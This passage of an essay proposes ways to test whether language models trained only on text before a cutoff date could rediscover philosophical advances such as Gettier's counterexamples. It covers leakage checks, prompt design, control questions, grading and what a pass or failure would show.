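*GPT-1964*, another relative of GPT-1900, stops at roughly the right date, but its training text includes newspapers up to 1964 and books only up to 1922. Its web page warns that it is "mostly useless" because it writes everything like a newspaper. A suitable model would need to be trained on the definitions of knowledge that Gettier attacked, which A. J. Ayer published in 1956 and Roderick Chisholm in 1957, and on the journals in which philosophers discussed such definitions. Much of this material is still in copyright, so the researchers would need permission to use it. Levine and colleagues avoided that problem by ending their training data at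 1930.

The researchers would also have to date each journal issue separately. Gettier's paper appeared in *Analysis*, which began in 1933, so dating the whole journal by its first issue would put his paper into the training text. They would also have to check new editions of older books, because a later introduction may mention him. To test for leaks, they could measure how well the model predicts each word of Gettier's paper and compare this with other papers on knowledge from the same year. If it predicts Gettier's much better, his argument has probably leaked into the training text.

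Part of the answer was already in print in 1948, when Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. Russell used the example to show that a true belief need not be knowledge, but he did not use it to challenge definitions of knowledge that also require justification. The researchers could train one model with this passage and another without it. If only the model trained with the passage succeeded, it would still have found a new use for Russell's example, which most of his readers did not do in the 15 years before 1963.

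Each copy of the model would read passages from Ayer and Chisholm and then get one of four prompts:

| Prompt | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Write a short paper that makes an important new point about knowledge. | Find both the question and the answer |
| Assess the view that knowledge is justified true belief. | Notice that the three conditions may not be enough |
| Can someone have a justified true belief that is not knowledge? | Find a case |
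| The same question, with a reminder that people can be justified in believing something false. | Add the luck that makes such a belief true |

The last two prompts suggest that a counterexample may exist, so half of the questions should use the same wording when there is none. For example, the researchers could ask whether someone can know something that is false, or be a widow without ever having married. If the model claims to find counterexamples to 90 percent of the faulty definitions and 85 percent of the sound ones, it has learned to object to almost any definition, and its success against justified true belief is little evidence that it can tell faulty definitions from sound ones.

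The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. If a model produces a good counterexample once in 1,000 tries, 10,000 tries will yield about ten, but whoever picks them out has done much of the philosophy. When Levine and colleagues tested programming, they counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. That is reasonable for programs because a computer can test all 100. In the Gettier test, the model should write a fixed number of drafts, say 100, and choose one to submit.

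*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) finds that models make more discoveries if more of the facts in their training data appear only once. Earlier research had linked this property to models making things up. So a model with more discoveries may also have made more wild guesses, which is another reason to count those guesses.

Graders could use a method from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which breaks the main finding of a target paper into smaller discoveries and looks for each one. Here they would check whether the person's belief is justified, whether it is true, whether it is true only by luck, and whether the model concludes that the definition fails. They should see the model's submissions in random order, mixed with answers from students who have never heard of Gettier. *From Text to Discovery* notes that experts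 can tell AI-written philosophy from human work better than chance, though less reliably than expected, so someone should rewrite all the answers in one plain style before the graders see them.

### A target from 2009

Testing AI on Nesov's counterfactual mugging, from March 2009, would allow a stronger model because far more text survives from the years just before it. Most of that text was digital from the start, so it has no scanning errors. Researchers have already built ChronoGPT, a family of models with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models of this kind have only 4 billion parameters, but developers could train much bigger ones on the available text.

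Grading would be easier too. The model would have to invent a game in which a policy of paying is profitable in advance, but the payment is a pure loss when it comes due. Anyone can check both conditions with arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about whether the player should pay, but the graders could give credit for the puzzle and ignore the model's own answer.

Leaks would be much harder to exclude for the counterfactual mugging than for Gettier's paper. A web page from 2007 may carry comments from 2012, or its owner may have rewritten it without changing the date. People had also discussed related ideas on mailing lists for years, so it is less clear what was new in March 2009. Gettier's paper is better for a clean test, and the counterfactual mugging is better for finding out what a capable model can do.

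### Weak models and leading questions

A model trained on old text may fail at philosophy because its general abilities are too weak. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The systems that settled open problems in mathematics in 2026 are far more capable than that.

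One of their methods could at least show when a failure is uninformative. Alongside talkie, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. Researchers could ask the twin of a model whose training data ends in 1962 to explain Gettier's counterexamples and apply them to an unfamiliar definition. If the twin couldn't do this even with Gettier in its training data, it would be pointless to expect the 1962 model to discover the counterexamples.

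Extra practice in mathematics might help a model trained only on old text reason better without revealing any later philosophy. Practice with a modern AI as the teacher is riskier. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, and after such training an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists popular on websites. A judge trained on Gettier's work could similarly reward answers that lean towards his argument.

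The prompt may also give away the question, and asking the question was a large part of the discovery, probably more than half in Gettier's case. Once a teacher asks for a justified true belief that is not knowledge, a bright student can often think of one, but hardly anybody asked before 1963. Researchers should therefore report the results for each prompt separately. A model that succeeded only with the last two prompts could still help people who already doubted a definition, but they could not rely on it to raise the doubt in the first place.

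### Agreement with philosophers

Gettier's paper counts as an advance because most philosophers accepted it. A test built on such papers may therefore measure agreement with philosophers, and a model that found a truth they had all missed would get no credit. Philosophers also don't all agree about Gettier, as the 2020 survey showed. Graders could partly allow for this by giving credit for a good case even if the model concludes that the lucky believer does have knowledge.

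Researchers could avoid more of the problem by choosing targets that come with a proof, such as Church's 1949 argument against Ayer's repaired rule for identifying meaningless statements. Anyone who knows some logic can check the argument, whatever they think of Ayer's philosophy. A model trained only on text from before 1949 could try to find it. Ayer's original rule would be a useful control, because many philosophers of the 1930s would have given high marks to a model that invented it.

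Future advances in philosophy may not resemble past ones. Every past advance used as a test is an idea that someone managed to think of and explain to others, and researchers will prefer advances that fit into a few pages. They could use several kinds, such as a counterexample, a new puzzle, and a definition like Turing's. But a question about copied minds might require a kind of idea that nobody has had yet, and past advances can't test whether an AI could produce one.

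### Grading work better than one's own

Philosophers could instead grade an AI's new work. They would not need an old corpus, and they could test the strongest models available. But they would lack hindsight, and the AI might be better at philosophy than they are.

Bentham's Bulldog is fairly optimistic about this, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. Graders could also treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as evidence of bad reasoning. The essay allows that, at some level, judging philosophy might no longer be easier than writing it.

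Experts have recognized some philosophical advances quickly and missed others at first. Philosophers saw the force of Gettier's argument almost at once, and the first attempt to repair the definition of knowledge he attacked appeared the same year. But when John Venn and Ernst Schröder, two of the leading logicians of the time, reviewed the 1879 book in which Frege introduced modern logic, they saw little advantage in it over existing methods. A reader can check Gettier's cases in a few minutes, whereas Frege's readers had to learn a strange notation before they could see what it was for. An AI far ahead of its graders might well produce more work like Frege's, whose value is hard to see at first.

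People can also see that two papers are better than anything they could write without being able to tell which is better. Bentham's Bulldog's plan to have each generation of AI grade the next depends on such comparisons, because the graders have to pick the best systems.

Models trained on old text could help test the plan. Researchers could give a model with a 1962 cutoff all the papers that *Analysis* published in 1963, without the authors' names, and ask which one matters most. Even a weak model might choose Gettier's paper, because choosing a paper is easier than writing one. If the model chose it but could not write anything like it, the model would be better at judging philosophy than at writing it, at least in this case. Researchers could repeat the test with models of different sizes and papers from other years to see whether this gap shrinks as models improve.

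### What a pass or a failure would show

A pass would be most informative if the model succeeded with the first prompt, on the draft it chose itself, and did not fall for the false leads. It would show that an AI can notice and answer a question that almost nobody was asking. To conclude that the AI is good at philosophy in general, developers would need passes on targets from several kinds of problems, because finding counterexamples to definitions may have little to do with judging a moral dilemma.

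A failure would show much less. Practically every philosopher who wrote about knowledge in the years before 1963 failed the same test, including Ayer and Chisholm, and they were good philosophers. Suppose that a competent model would pass 30 percent of the time and an incompetent one 1 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is competent by

0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30,

while a failure multiplies them by

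0.70 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.71,

which should hardly change anyone's mind. Failures on 20 unrelated targets would reduce the odds about a thousandfold. But researchers would first have to find 20 philosophical advances with clear dates, and keep every one of them out of the training text.
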